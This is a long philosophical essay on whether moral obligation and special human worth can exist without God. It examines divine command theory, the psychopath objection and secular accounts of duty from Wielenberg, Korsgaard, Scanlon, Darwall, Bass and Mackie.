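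Craig's example of the lion does not help his case, since a lion has no duties even if God exists. That is presumably because it cannot recognise moral claims, and an atheist can point out that most adult humans can. Craig's question about who imposes our duties is harder to answer, but in asking it he assumes that someone must impose them.

Another of his examples suggests a better reason for that assumption. It would be good to become a doctor, a firefighter or a farmer, but nobody has a duty to become any one of them. Something must therefore turn some good acts into required ones. Bass illustrates the puzzle with a scale of acts from 0 to 100, on which 75 is the least that morality requires. Going from 100 to 75 is permissible, but going from 75 to 74 is not, though the loss is much smaller. The scale itself does not explain why the line falls at 75. A command could explain it, because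 people either comply with a command or do not.

Robert Adams (1987) gives a further reason in *Divine Commands and the Social Nature of Obligation*. He argues that relationships between people already explain part of what obligations do, including how they motivate us and why breaking them brings guilt. Theories that appeal only to human relationships run into problems, which he thinks a theory can handle better if it counts God as the most important participant. This fits the way people think about duty better than Craig's lion does. But if God has a good reason for drawing the line at 75, that reason might explain the line without his command.

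### The crude theory and Socrates' question

Bass describes a crude divine command theory that makes four claims:

1. God's command is enough to make an act obligatory, and his prohibition is enough to make it wrong.
2. Without God's command or prohibition, no act is obligatory or wrong.
3. God does not forbid acts because they are already wrong, or command them because they are already right.
4. God could have commanded anything at all, and people would then have had a duty to do it.

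The main difficulty comes from Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*. Euthyphro says that the pious is what the gods love, and Socrates asks whether they love it because it is pious or whether it is pious because they love it. The same question arises about God's commands. If God commands kindness because it is right, it would be right without his command. If kindness is right only because God commands it, then duty is arbitrary, since he could have made cruelty right instead, or made it a duty to avoid cracks in the pavement.

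The same claims also imply that torturing babies for fun would not be wrong if God had never forbidden it, and that refusing to do it would be wrong if he had commanded it. Most people are more certain that such torture is wrong than they are of any theory of obligation, so they have good reason to reject a theory that makes its wrongness depend on what God happened to say.

The fourth problem is a regress. If people need a command from God to have a duty not to steal, they seem to need another command to have a duty to obey the first, and so on without end. Anscombe thought this objection was confused. Someone who said that a judge's verdict counts only if a further verdict supports accepting it would not understand what a verdict is. She argued that divine law similarly creates obligations as the rules of a game do, and that it makes no sense to look for an earlier obligation to obey it.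 That stops the regress, but players can still ask why they should play this game. A mafia godfather also gives commands, and believers need to explain why God's commands create duties when the godfather's do not.

Morriston (2009), in *What if God commanded something terrible?*, examines three responses to the idea that God might command something evil. Believers can say that an essentially good God could not do so, change the theory so that nobody would have a duty to obey, or accept the duty and appeal to God's transcendence. The third response requires people to give up the judgements about cruelty that a theory of wrongness should explain.

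### Adams's modified theory

Adams (1979) revises the theory in *Divine Command Metaethics Modified Again*, beginning with the role that wrongness plays in people's thinking. Whatever wrongness is, it must belong to most of the kinds of act that people have believed to be wrong, or the theory would be about something else. Analysing the word "wrong" can reveal this role but not which property fills it. Adams proposes that the property is being contrary to the commands of a loving God. If he is right, wrongness could not have been anything else, just as water could not have been anything but H2O.

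On Adams's theory, God can make his commands known through conscience, moral reasoning or other people's advice, as well as through scripture, so atheists can recognise wrong acts and use the word "wrong" competently. Whether an act is wrong does not depend on what people think of it, because their opinions do not change what God has commanded.

Requiring God to be loving rules out duties to be cruel, since a loving God would not command cruelty for its own sake. *Adams on the nature of obligation*, a chapter on his later work, points out that this requirement does not work if God's love is jealous or strongly preferential. A god who loved one people and cared little for the rest might well command cruelty to outsiders.

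Adams also needs an account of goodness that does not depend on commands. As Bass explains, a fact about what is good must keep God's commands from being bad, because another command might itself be bad, and the theory says that all obligations come from commands. In *Divine command theory and psychopathy*, Wielenberg (2020) reports that Adams holds roughly that things other than God are good to the extent that they faithfully resemble him. Kindness is then good before God commands it, which gives him a reason to command it, and his command makes it required rather than merely better. In Reasonable Faith's *Can We Be Good without God*, Craig similarly describes our duties as constituted by commands that express God's moral nature.

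This answers Socrates' question about commands but raises a similar one about God's character. Bass imagines Clod, an all-powerful and all-knowing creator who is cruel, and asks why Clod could not have existed instead of God. If goodness were resemblance to whoever made the world, cruelty would be good in Clod's world. If God is a better standard than Clod because he is loving, then love seems to be good for some reason other than God's having it. A theist can reply that God exists necessarily, so Clod is impossible. That would secure God's goodness but wouldn't explain why love is good.

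The comparison with water also makes the theory less useful to Craig. If chemists had found something other than H2O in rivers and lakes, people would have concluded that water was that substance, not that there was no water. Similarly, if no loving God exists, some other property may fill the role of wrongness. Craig must therefore also argue that nothing else could fill it. Bass thinks a secular theory can fill it, given the facts about goodness that Adams already relies on.

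C. Stephen Evans, another leading defender of the theory, also thinks that God's commands explain only part of ethics. Bass quotes him as saying that a divine command theory is "far from constituting a complete ethic." Evans thinks it needs separate accounts of goodness, which natural law might provide, and of the virtues. He also holds that God gives commands for people's own good, so that they can live with meaning and purpose, and that everyone has moral obligations simply by being human.

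Some Christians would give commands an even smaller role. In *God and Ethics*, Baggett (2023) summarises Martin Jakobsen's argument that the New Testament puts becoming like Christ ahead of obeying a law. Jakobsen bases morality on imitating God, so one can reject divine command theory without separating morality from God.

### Sincere non-believers

Adams and Evans say that a command must reach the people it binds. Adams remarks that games in which one player is guilty for failing to guess the other's unexpressed wishes "are not nice games", even when the other player is God. Evans says that a law passed in secret would hardly bind citizens. But sincere non-believers do not recognise any command as coming from God, so the theory may seem to leave them without duties.

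Defenders of the theory usually reply that people need to recognise a command's authority but not its source. Matthew Flannagan, one such defender, imagines John reading a sign on a beachfront property that tells him not to enter. John does not know who put it up, but he understands that he must keep out and would be to blame if he went in. Anscombe's remarks about law support this reply. She held that people can be subject to a law they have never thought of as law, and noted that believers in natural divine law thought every adult received it through their knowledge of good and evil.

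The sign is an imperfect parallel because John assumes that some owner put it up, while an atheist thinks that nobody issued the demands of morality. If John took the sign for a prop left by a film crew, he would probably ignore it. But many atheists still regard cruelty as forbidden to them, and Adams suggests that it is enough if God intends them to recognise a requirement as extremely authoritative. The reply therefore works for most non-believers, though it makes God's commands less like ordinary ones.

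### Psychopaths

Erik Wielenberg's later objection concerns people who may be unable to recognise moral authority at all. It grew out of his exchange with critics of his earlier work, as Flannagan, one of those critics, explains in Moral Apologetics' *The Psychopath Objection to Divine Command Theory* (2019). With its assumption about communication stated as a premise, the argument runs:

1. Some psychopaths cannot grasp the authority and force of moral demands.
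2. God commands a person to do something only if that person can recognise the requirement as extremely authoritative and as having imperative force.
3. So God has given these psychopaths no commands.
4. So if divine command theory is true, they have no moral obligations.
5. But every psychopath has some moral obligations.
6. So divine command theory is false.

Wielenberg bases the second premise on Adams's remarks about communication and supports the first with research on psychopathy. One psychopath said he had knocked a petrol station attendant unconscious because he wanted beer and going home for his wallet was inconvenient. The serial rapist and murderer Brian Dugan often gave women he had raped his name and telephone number and told them to call him. Psychopaths can plan terrible acts and carry them out, whereas newborns and people with advanced dementia, who may also have no duties,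 can hardly act on intentions at all.

On Wielenberg's argument, these psychopaths would have done nothing wrong, which is different from doing wrong but having an excuse that spares them blame. This is awkward for Craig, who has himself objected that atheism cannot explain why a psychopath does anything morally wrong.

Johnson (2023), in *Is It Morally Permissible for Some People to Rape and Murder?*, argues against the first premise. Psychopaths feel little guilt or compassion, but they may still know that they ought to do what is right. Johnson borrows David Baggett's comparison with someone who knows of strong reasons to diet but has no inclination to do it. Psychopathy also comes in degrees. Johnson quotes Baggett's observation that almost no studies of psychopaths' moral judgement include people who score above 34 out of 40 on the standard checklist.

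Wielenberg is indeed more confident than this evidence allows, but a person can know the moral rules without knowing that they bind him. Eric Matthews, whom Wielenberg quotes, suggests that psychopaths understand a moral standard only as a rule people conventionally accept. Someone who sees the ban on murder as a dress code knows what others demand of him, but may not grasp that he has a duty. Johnson adds that God could inform psychopaths through reason, parents, culture or direct speech, but this would help only if they could recognise moral authority in one of those forms.

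In *Divine Command Theory, Robust Normative Realism, and the Argument from Psychopathy*, Pruett (2023) rejects the fifth premise instead. He argues that people have a duty only if they would be to blame for breaking it, and that nobody is to blame for ignoring moral reasons they cannot detect. He applies this to people who score at least 34 on the checklist. Such people are very rare, and he notes that the murderer Jeffrey Dahmer scored 22. The acts of people who score that high can still be bad, and others have a duty to stop them.

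Wielenberg had anticipated this reply and thought it clashed with the reasons believers give for God's commands. Craig, for example, says that without such commands evildoers would literally get away with murder. Pruett answers that commanding people who cannot perceive morality would be as futile as shouting at the deaf, and that God may have reasons not to cure their moral incapacity in this life.

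Evans rejects Pruett's link between duty and blame. He told Pruett that someone who knows an act is forbidden has an obligation not to do it, and that a person who cannot respond to this knowledge has at most an excuse. Psychopaths who know right from wrong but do not care would therefore still have obligations, so the dispute again depends on what psychopaths know.

Adams's remarks suggest another way God's commands could bind everyone. Adams would not want people to think that his lectures on Kant meant only what every student could understand. Likewise, God might address all adults through moral feelings that almost all of them share, and so bind even the few who lack them. Wielenberg replies with the example of a city that puts up stop signs handwritten in crayon and tells everyone in the neighbourhood except you that they are official. You have no duty to stop just because the others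 know. An all-knowing God would have less excuse than the city for leaving someone out.

Pruett also discusses Flannagan's distinction between objective duties, which depend on the actual circumstances, and subjective duties, which depend on what a person believes. Police in Auckland shot David Cerven after he pretended to have a gun. Flannagan says that they had an objective duty not to shoot an unarmed man, but that their beliefs made the shooting subjectively permissible. A psychopath might similarly have an objective duty that he cannot see. But under divine command theory, such a duty requires a command, so the theory's defender must still explain how God commanded the psychopath. Wielenberg (2023) maintains in *The Psychopath Challenge to Divine Command Theory* that Flannagan's reply does not rescue the theories of Adams, Evans or Craig.

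Johnson and Pruett both argue that Wielenberg's own secular theory has the same problem. Wielenberg has written that any being with certain abilities, including telling right from wrong, has rights and duties. Johnson infers that psychopaths who lack one of these abilities would have no rights or duties, but this does not follow, because Wielenberg claims only that the abilities are sufficient, not that they are necessary. Pruett's argument is stronger. Wielenberg defines obligations as decisive reasons that people ought to respond to, and if "ought" implies "can", people who cannot respond have no obligations. A secular philosopher can reply that a moral reason still exists when someone is unable to see it. Adams would find this reply harder to make, because on his account a command does not exist until God has somehow communicated it.

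Defenders of the theory can therefore accept that a few people do terrible things without doing wrong, but this is hard to believe. Alternatively, they can hold that God's commands bind people who cannot recognise their authority, but this gives up much of what Adams and Evans say about communication. Neither problem refutes the theory outright, especially while it remains unclear whether any psychopath is completely unable to grasp moral authority.

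### Duties to whom?

If divine command theory succeeds, it explains what makes duties binding, but not why human beings should rank above other animals. Being subject to God's commands cannot give every human being special worth, because newborns cannot understand commands and people with profound cognitive impairment may never be able to. Commands addressed to others can protect these human beings, but God could also issue commands that protect pigs.

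How much protection pigs have would depend on what God commands and why. Adams suggests that God has reason to forbid acts such as murder and torture because they violate an excellent being, and on his account excellence consists in resembling God. If human beings resemble God more than pigs do, God may have reason to protect them more strongly. But that difference in rank would come from Adams's account of goodness and would exist before God commanded anything. If the resemblance consisted in reason or moral understanding, it would exclude the same human beings that the capacity reading of God's image excludes. And if God forbids acts because they are bad, as Craig says of rape, the badness of a pig's suffering gives God a reason to forbid people to cause it.

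## Moral obligation without a lawgiver

Philosophers who believe in moral obligation but not in a divine lawgiver have to explain what makes an act required instead of merely good. A promise that can be broken in secret is a useful test. Suppose Ben is emigrating and asks his friend Anna to put flowers on his mother's grave every spring. Anna promises. Ben will never come back or ask about it, and nobody else visits the grave, so nobody would notice if Anna stayed at home. Most people still think she ought to go. She would have no such duty if she had not promised, so the duty must somehow come from the promise.

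A believer may point out that God would know. That could move Anna to go, but being found out, even by God, is not what makes breaking a promise wrong.

### Reasons that add up to a duty

Erik Wielenberg, who raised the objection about psychopaths, also defends a secular form of moral realism. As Crozat (2025) explains in *A View on the Possibility of an Ethics Without God*, Wielenberg thinks that properties such as being evil are real but do not reduce to natural or supernatural ones. He holds that some moral truths are basic, meaning that they are necessarily true and nothing outside them explains why. Lowder quotes an example in which Wielenberg could save a baby from torture by lifting a finger, without sacrificing anything morally important. Wielenberg says he would have a duty to lift it simply because the torture is so bad, whatever his relationship to the baby or to a creator.

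Anna has no such evil to prevent, so her duty needs a different basis. Wielenberg (2022) proposes in *Divine Commands Are Unnecessary for Moral Obligation* that different facts make up our duties in different situations. A promise can combine with the relationship between the two people and other features of the case to create a duty. Anna's friendship with Ben is valuable, and keeping her word expresses respect for it. Both facts hold even if Ben never learns what she did.

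Wielenberg argues that Robert Adams's own views imply that moral obligations can exist without divine commands. Adams accepts that some things are good or bad before God commands anything, and that their goodness gives people reasons to act. Wielenberg imagines that he has promised his wife to stop staying out late drinking, which has damaged their marriage. Early one evening at a bar, his companions turn to hard liquor, and he foresees a good chance that he will take part in a murder if he stays. Adams grants that murder would be horrible even if God had not forbidden it. Wielenberg therefore has powerful reasons to go home and no strong reason to stay. His wife has a right to expect him to go, and he would be guilty and blameworthy if he stayed. Adams and C. Stephen Evans treat these features as marks of obligation, and all of them are present here without a divine command.

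A command from God would add more reasons to act, but Wielenberg finds it implausible that adding to reasons that are already decisive could turn a non-duty into a duty. A command would also add a literal demand, but Wielenberg replies that Adams offers no support for the claim that every obligation must involve one. If theists simply define obligation that way, he argues, the dispute is only about a word. He allows that God's commands, if there are any, could create further duties, such as loving one's neighbours with all one's heart, which would otherwise be optional.

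The threat of murder makes the example persuasive, but it also makes it hard to tell how much the promise contributes. Anna's reasons are much weaker. Adams describes a case in which the balance of moral reasons is against walking on a lawn, but nobody should worry much or feel guilty about doing it. He suggests there is no obligation to keep off. If Anna's reasons resemble those, they will not add up to a duty. Wielenberg would have to say that a promise is a special kind of reason because it gives Ben a claim on her.

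In *Mailbag*, an April 2022 reply, David Baggett agrees that the man at the bar has a real obligation but asks why anyone should keep promises at all. He thinks Wielenberg's example sounds plausible mainly to people who already believe in objective duties, and many secular philosophers do not. Baggett prefers to ask what best explains moral facts as a whole, and his answer is God. He adds that wrongdoing is first of all against God, as King David recognised after his sin with Bathsheba.

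Baggett also points to a minimal command theory, on which God's commands are enough to create duties but not necessary for them. Wielenberg can accept this theory, and anyone who holds it must give up the second premise of the argument from duty, that an obligation binding on everyone needs someone with authority over everyone to impose it. Baggett's question about promises is a better challenge, but theists face it too. If Anna's duty came only from God's command, breaking her promise would seem to wrong God, as tearing up Nathan's toy wrongs Nathan. Baggett allows that we can wrong other people as well, so he also needs to explain why Anna would wrong Ben.

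### Laws people give themselves

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who develops ideas from Immanuel Kant, thinks realists stop too early. Someone who doubts that she must keep a promise learns little from hearing that it is simply a fact that she must. Korsgaard starts instead from what anyone has to do in order to act for a reason:

1. People can step back from a desire and ask whether it gives them a reason to act.
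2. To answer, they need a principle, and their principles express how they think of themselves, for example as a friend, a doctor or a citizen.
3. Their obligations come from what that identity rules out. Someone who says "I couldn't live with myself if I did that" means that the act would destroy her sense of who she is.
4. People need some such identity because they are human, and so have to act for reasons. Anyone who acts at all must therefore value her own humanity.
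5. A person who values humanity will accept principles that all rational beings could agree to act on together.

Philosophy News quotes the conclusion she draws from the fourth step in *The Sources of Normativity*: "Enlightenment morality is true."

Korsgaard uses a case like Anna's to argue that moral feelings cannot explain obligation by themselves. A lawyer finds that a dead client made a later will, leaving his money to a worthless nephew instead of medical research. She could destroy the new will without anyone knowing. She would disapprove of herself, but if she believes she has this feeling only because injustice usually does harm, and that this injustice would do good, she has grounds to ignore it. On Korsgaard's view, she should ask instead whether she could accept her principle as a law. Similarly, Anna would know what she had done even if she hid it from Ben. If she thinks of herself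 as someone whose word Ben can rely on, she cannot also endorse breaking it whenever nobody would know.

Anscombe ridiculed the idea of making laws for oneself. Robert Stern's *Divine Commands and Secular Demands* (2014) quotes an older version of the complaint by John Selden: "I cannot bind myself, for I may untie myself again". Lowder cites the philosopher G. A. Cohen's reply that a sovereign who makes a law for everyone is subject to it until he repeals it. Korsgaard has a stronger answer, because she thinks nobody who acts for reasons can repeal the requirement to value humanity. Lowder adds that Kant meant a law of reason that binds every rational agent, whereas Anscombe treated self-legislation as a private decision.

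The argument is weak where it moves from the value of Anna's humanity to the value of Ben's. Korsgaard grants that her first three steps do not rule out an egoist, who thinks of herself only as the guardian of her own interests. Perhaps the egoist must value her own ability to choose, but it does not obviously follow that she must value anyone else's. Even if people cannot act without treating humanity as valuable, they could be mistaken about its value.

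### Justifying oneself to others

In T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, as Lowder summarises it, people act wrongly when they cannot justify what they do to others by appealing to principles that nobody affected could reasonably reject. Anyone who relies on a promise has a strong objection to a principle that lets people break promises whenever the other person would never find out. Ben wants flowers on the grave, and he doesn't get them just because he never learns they are missing. Anna could object that a stricter principle would take up her afternoon, but her objection is weaker than his, especially since she was free not to promise. She therefore cannot justify to Ben her staying at home, even if she never has to try.

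Nobody has agreed to these principles, and the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, whom Lowder quotes, said that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". That would be a serious objection if Anna's duty came from agreeing to something, but a contractualist can say that the imagined agreement only shows which principles people can justify to one another. The harder problem is to say why a particular objection is reasonable. If it is reasonable to object to secret promise-breaking because it wrongs the person who relied on the promise, then the agreement does not explain why it is wrong. Scanlon has to rely on reasons that are not yet judgements of right and wrong, such as Ben's interest in being able to depend on Anna. Crozat notes that Scanlon treats the idea of a reason as basic and does not explain it further. Scanlon's theory therefore needs an unexplained starting point, as Wielenberg's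 does.

Stephen Darwall agrees with Anscombe that moral obligation involves demands, but thinks people can make these demands of one another. Someone who breaks a moral duty is accountable to other people, while someone who ignores good evidence reasons badly but need not answer to anyone for it. On this view, Anna gave Ben the standing to demand that she visit the grave. He keeps that standing even if he never learns that he has grounds for complaint, just as a man can have a right to get his money back from a thief he never noticed.

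According to Stern, Darwall also argues that divine command theory leads to his own view. God's authority differs from mere power only if people who disobey him should blame themselves. Blaming oneself means holding oneself to account, and Darwall infers that people who can do this have the authority to make moral demands on themselves and on others. Stern rejects this inference because people are blamed for ignoring reasons they already had, whereas a command gives them new reasons. A soldier's comrades can blame him for ignoring the sergeant's order to do press-ups, but they have no authority to give the order themselves. Likewise, God could be the only lawgiver even if everyone may blame those who break the law. This objection defends divine command theory but doesn't show that Darwall's own account is false.

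A more direct problem for Darwall is that people also make unjust demands, sometimes with the support of whole societies. Bass observes that a crude theory based on social demands has much the same difficulties as one based on God's commands. Darwall therefore needs a standard for legitimate demands. Scanlon's principle could supply one, since Ben's demand is easy to justify to Anna and a gangster's demand for protection money is not. But then the demand does not fully explain the duty.

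### An observer in place of a commander

Robert Bass argues that modern divine command theorists have already provided what a secular theory needs. They hold that truths about what is good limit God's commands, which rules out duties to be cruel. God must be unable to change some of these truths, or he could make cruelty good. Bass concludes that the fundamental ones are necessary, and so would hold in any possible world without God. Theists who think God exists necessarily will deny that such a world is possible, but they still rely on truths about what a loving God would and would not command.

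Bass uses these truths to construct an ideal observer theory. In the philosopher Roderick Firth's influential 1952 version, moral facts depend on how a perfectly informed and unbiased observer would respond. In Bass's version, an act is required if a certain kind of being would command it. This being would know everything, vividly grasp how those affected would experience the act, and be impartial and loving. The being need not exist. Its commands would match those of a loving God, would not depend on human opinion, and would distinguish just as sharply between what people must do and what would merely be good. Bass prefers this theory because it is simpler, requiring no actual commander. He admits that this simplicity is no advantage for someone who has other reasons to believe in God.

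Adams had considered a similar theory and objected that in some cases there may be no fact about what a loving God would command. For example, he thinks a loving God could have given different rules about euthanasia. A real God could choose one of them, but an imaginary observer cannot. Bass replies that if several rules are equally good, perhaps none of them needs to be compulsory. If a common rule would help, for example by avoiding confusion, people can choose one themselves, perhaps by majority vote, and their choice would be no more arbitrary than God's.

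A hypothetical observer still cannot make a real demand, any more than a hypothetical benefactor can earn real gratitude. Bass accepts this and says that people owe their duties to one another, not to the observer, so Anna owes the visit to Ben. Even if every duty is owed to someone, it does not follow that all duties are owed to the same person. Babies and future generations cannot make demands, but other people can do so on their behalf.

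This makes the observer a test of what Anna must do, while Ben makes the demand. But presumably the observer would tell her to go because Ben has a claim on her. If that claim explains her duty, the observer is as unnecessary as the commander. Bass could say that the observer's verdict turns a reason into a requirement, but it is puzzling how a verdict that nobody delivers could do that.

### Unexplained necessary truths

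William Lane Craig complains that secular realists draw up a "shopping list" of whatever moral truths they need. Realists say that moral properties depend necessarily on natural ones, so two situations alike in every natural respect must also be alike morally. Craig asks why this dependence holds. Wielenberg (2012), in *An Inconsistency in Craig's Defence of the Moral Argument*, reads this as an objection to any theory of morality that leaves a necessary connection unexplained.

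Craig's own theory has such connections. To avoid making duty arbitrary, he says that at least some of God's commands follow necessarily from God's nature. Craig can explain why God's commands create duties by saying that a duty is something God commands. But God's nature and his command not to rape are two different things, so Craig needs another explanation of why the first guarantees the second. He says that God forbids rape because it is bad. But Craig holds that what is good is not always a duty, and Wielenberg adds that what is bad is not always wrong, since someone may have only bad options. The badness of rape therefore cannot fully explain why God must forbid it. Saying that a loving God would have to command love only introduces another necessary connection.

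Wielenberg sympathises with the reply that explanations must end somewhere, but a secular realist can make the same reply. His argument shows that Craig holds his opponents to a standard that Craig's own theory does not meet. A theist with a less demanding standard could still argue that appealing to God leaves fewer moral facts unexplained, since Wielenberg has not shown that the two theories explain equally much.

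Michael Huemer thinks morality needs no explanation. In *Groundless Morals*, based on his 2021 chapter about a debate between Craig and Wielenberg, he compares asking where morality comes from to asking where the fact that 2 is less than 3 comes from. He says pain is necessarily bad and nothing could have caused it to be bad. This is plausible for pain but less convincing for the duty to keep a secret promise, because a thoughtful person could understand the claim that we have this duty and still doubt it.

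Huemer also says that Craig's theory is a form of subjectivism, because it makes duties depend on the attitudes of an observer, although an unusual one. Crozat quotes Huemer's definition, on which a property is subjective if whether something has it depends at least partly on how observers respond or would respond. Divine command theory is subjectivist by that definition, but God's commands are still objective in Craig's sense because they do not depend on human opinion. The disagreement is therefore partly about what "subjective" means. Huemer's definition would also count Bass's theory as subjectivist, since that theory refers to how an observer would respond.

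Huemer also asks what would follow if God had never forbidden torture. Craig can answer that God's nature required him to forbid it, but this is one of the necessary connections that Wielenberg says Craig has not explained.

### Answering to someone

Theists also object that without God, nobody has the authority to hold everyone to account. In Anna's case, nobody else will even know there is anything to hold her to account for. Secular philosophers can name people she is answerable to, including Ben and, for Korsgaard, Anna herself. But Ben will never hold her to account, and she may forgive herself easily.

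This shows that people can do wrong and still escape blame. Bass argues that the possibility of blame cannot create a duty, because unjustified blame is no sign that Anna broke a duty, and blaming her is justified only if she has already broken one. Blameworthiness therefore does not depend on anyone's power to blame.

The objection is stronger as a point about justice. Crozat thinks that ethics does not require God but, like Kant, he thinks it reasonable to suppose that God exists so that some aspects of justice can be realised. Without God, many people who keep burdensome promises will never be rewarded, and many who break them will never be punished. That is a reason to hope for a final judgement, but it does not make Anna's duty depend on one.

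### Evolution and moral knowledge

Another objection is that even if there are moral truths without God, people would probably not know them. Evolution favours beliefs that help people survive and have children, whether or not those beliefs are true. Crozat writes that Craig and J. P. Moreland find it "fantastically improbable" that blind evolution produced creatures who happen to respond to an independent realm of moral values.

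Wielenberg (2014), in *Can moral laws exist without God?*, discusses a related problem raised by the philosopher Gilbert Harman. A physicist who sees a trail in a cloud chamber and thinks "there goes a proton" can say that a proton caused the trail. Someone who sees hoodlums set fire to a cat and thinks that it is wrong cannot say that the wrongness caused anything. If moral facts have no effects, it is hard to see how people could detect them. Robert Adams thinks that appealing to God can solve this problem. Wielenberg hopes to solve it without God or any mysterious moral sense, partly by drawing on psychological research into how people form moral beliefs.

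Huemer replies that evolved moral instincts would not explain why moral beliefs have changed in one direction. Societies have been converging on broadly liberal values, much as beliefs in other subjects have improved and converged. He thinks moral knowledge is a by-product of general intelligence. But people can also converge because they influence one another. One commenter on Huemer's article credited Christianity with Western moral progress. Huemer needs to show that people moved towards liberal values because they reasoned better, which the trend alone does not show.

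The objection mainly threatens moral realism. If Korsgaard is right, people discover their duties by thinking about what they can consistently will, so they don't need to detect a separate realm of moral facts. Evolution still had to give them the ability to reason, but theists and atheists both rely on that ability when they argue about morality.

David Kyle Johnson (2025), in *Whether God Exists Is Irrelevant to Ethics*, argues that theists are no better placed than atheists to know their duties. Believers disagree about what God commands, and in the Bible God orders the killing of the Midianites. Scholars who deny that God gave such an order rely on their own judgement that genocide is wrong. Theists can answer that God gave people this judgement, as Adams's appeal to conscience suggests. This would explain why people's moral sense is roughly reliable, but theists would still have to use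 that sense to decide which commands are God's. Atheists use it too, but they have a less complete account of why anyone should trust it.

### Does God's existence make a difference?

In an article for an issue of *Religions* on whether ethics is possible without God, Crozat argues that nobody knows whether God exists, since well-informed experts disagree and neither side has a conclusive argument. Assuming that morality is real, he infers that for all anyone knows, morality exists without God. This inference also requires that nobody knows whether real moral duties depend on God. If someone knew that they did, then assuming that such duties exist would settle that God exists too. Crozat's point about disagreement among experts supports this further premise as well, but the argument then shows only that whether morality exists without God remains an open question.

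Crozat then considers four defenses of ethics without God, based on Euthyphro's problem, human compassion, reason, and moral standards that exist as abstract objects. He finds none of them conclusive but leans toward reason. One objection to basing duty on compassion is that a fact about what people feel does not show what they ought to do. The same objection might apply to facts about reason. Crozat replies that principles of reason are already rules about what to do, so a person who violates them is open to criticism.

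Johnson goes further and denies that God could help. He asks what makes a moral statement true. The statement that a bottle is on the table is true because of where the bottle is. God's forbidding murder makes it true that God forbids murder, but Johnson denies that it makes murder wrong. If a lawyer who knew the law perfectly said that something was illegal, it would be illegal, but not because the lawyer said so.

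The comparison assumes that God reports moral facts, whereas Adams thinks that God's commands create them, more as a legislature creates laws. If being wrong just is being contrary to a loving God's commands, then God does make murder wrong by forbidding it. Johnson would need to show that wrongness is something different. He also doubts that an amount of happiness, or the logic of Kant's principles, is enough to make a moral statement true. His argument is therefore stronger as a case against the idea that God gives theists an easy advantage than as a case for secular theories.

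### No objective duties

The Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie took a third position, known as error theory. On this view, people who call an act wrong are trying to state an objective fact, but there are no such facts, so their claim is false. Anna may want to keep her promise because she is fond of Ben, but in Mackie's view her belief that she has an objective duty to keep it is mistaken.

Mackie mainly argued that objective values would be "queer", meaning unlike anything else we know of. People say that causing pain for fun is wrong because it is cruel, and Mackie asked what in the world this "because" refers to, since something must connect the natural fact of cruelty with the supposed moral fact of wrongness. He also thought people could detect such moral facts only through a special kind of intuition, which he found a poor explanation.

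Mackie was an atheist, but he thought God might explain the connection. According to Wielenberg, Mackie wrote in 1982 that such odd features were unlikely to have arisen without an all-powerful God to create them. Theists who are sure that duties exist use his argument to infer that God exists.

Wielenberg rejects both conclusions because he accepts duties that hold without God, even if the connection between cruelty and wrongness is basic. Someone who finds that connection too strange to believe has some reason to prefer Mackie's view. But the claim that causing pain for fun is wrong seems more certain than the principle that every real fact must resemble the facts of science. Korsgaard avoids Mackie's conclusion in another way, by explaining duties through what people must accept to act, without adding a strange new kind of fact.

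Error theory would also undermine the claim that human beings objectively matter more than animals. An error theorist can still care more about people than about pigs, or campaign against factory farms. But she must deny both that farming pigs is objectively wrong and that people have an objective moral right to do it.

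## Special human worth without God

Nicholas Wolterstorff thinks secular philosophers can already explain the rights of most people. In The Immanent Frame's *Secular accounts* (2009), he calls theories like Kant's "entirely adequate" for human beings who can act for reasons and plan their lives. He challenges secular philosophers to explain why human beings without these capacities have a worth that chimpanzees and pigs lack. He adds that he very much wants an adequate secular account to exist.

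Secular philosophers have proposed at least five grounds for special human worth. One way to test them is to imagine visitors from another planet whose adults talk, make plans and keep promises as human adults do. If the visitors would have the same worth as humans under a given theory, then worth in that theory depends on something humans happen to have rather than on being human.

### Reason and moral agency

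On Kant's principle, a being has dignity, a worth above any price, if it can act for reasons and govern itself by moral law. If the being must have this ability now, the visitors have dignity and pigs do not. Chimpanzees have it only if a limited ability to act for reasons is enough. Wolterstorff objects that newborns, adults with advanced dementia and people with profound cognitive impairments would then lack dignity. A Kantian can reply that these people have moral claims on some other basis, such as their capacity to suffer. But pigs can suffer too, so this capacity would not place every human being above pigs.

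The American political theorist George Kateb starts from the human species instead. In *Human Dignity*, a summary of his book of the same name, Kateb (2011) gives what he calls a purely secular defence of the claims that all individuals have equal status and that the human species has a higher stature than any other. He argues that language frees human beings from complete control by natural causes and lets them create a second world alongside the natural one. Only humans, he says, can know the truth about nature, admire it and look after it. Kateb concludes that humanity is the highest species because it is the only one that is partly non-natural.

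For Kateb, dignity concerns what human beings are, not how much they suffer. A Commonweal review of the book illustrates this with Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, where drugged and manipulated people suffer very little. Kateb thinks something is still badly wrong there, because these people never become the impressive beings they could have been.

However, being unusual does not make a species superior. In *Human Dignity*, another review of the book, Debes (2011) suggests that a theory of dignity only needs to show that humans are distinctive. Commonweal's reviewer asks why it should matter to the rest of nature that humans admire it. If it matters only to humans, Kateb has assumed the human point of view that he set out to justify.

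Kateb insists that severely disabled people must be treated as human beings, and the reviewer calls this insistence dogmatic. Kateb could answer that every member shares in the stature of the species, and Debes quotes him as saying that each one deserves treatment that fits its high worth. But belonging to a group does not usually give someone a share in its achievements. Being English, for example, does not give anyone a share of Shakespeare's merit as a writer. Kateb still needs to explain why a person who will never use language shares in what language makes possible just by being human. The visitors would apparently have the same stature as humans, since they can also understand and admire nature.

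### A rational nature

In *The Nature and Basis of Human Dignity*, an essay for the US President's Council on Bioethics, Lee and George (2008) base worth on what kind of thing an individual is. They hold that every individual with a rational nature has full moral worth. A rational nature includes a basic capacity for conceptual thought and free choice, even in someone who cannot yet use it, can no longer use it or will never be able to.

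All three human cases qualify for full worth on Patrick Lee and Robert George's view. They exclude chimpanzees and pigs because they think conceptual thought differs in kind from perception. An animal can see that two shapes are alike, but they argue that only human beings grasp what it is to be a square. They would also give the visitors full respect, so being human is enough for full worth but not necessary.

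George holds in *Natural Law and the Recovery of Human Freedom* (2024) that these grounds remain whether or not anyone believes in a divine source of morality. The argument does not mention God, though it uses the Catholic Church's definition of a person. Lee and George also assume that humans have a non-material aspect, which many atheists would deny.

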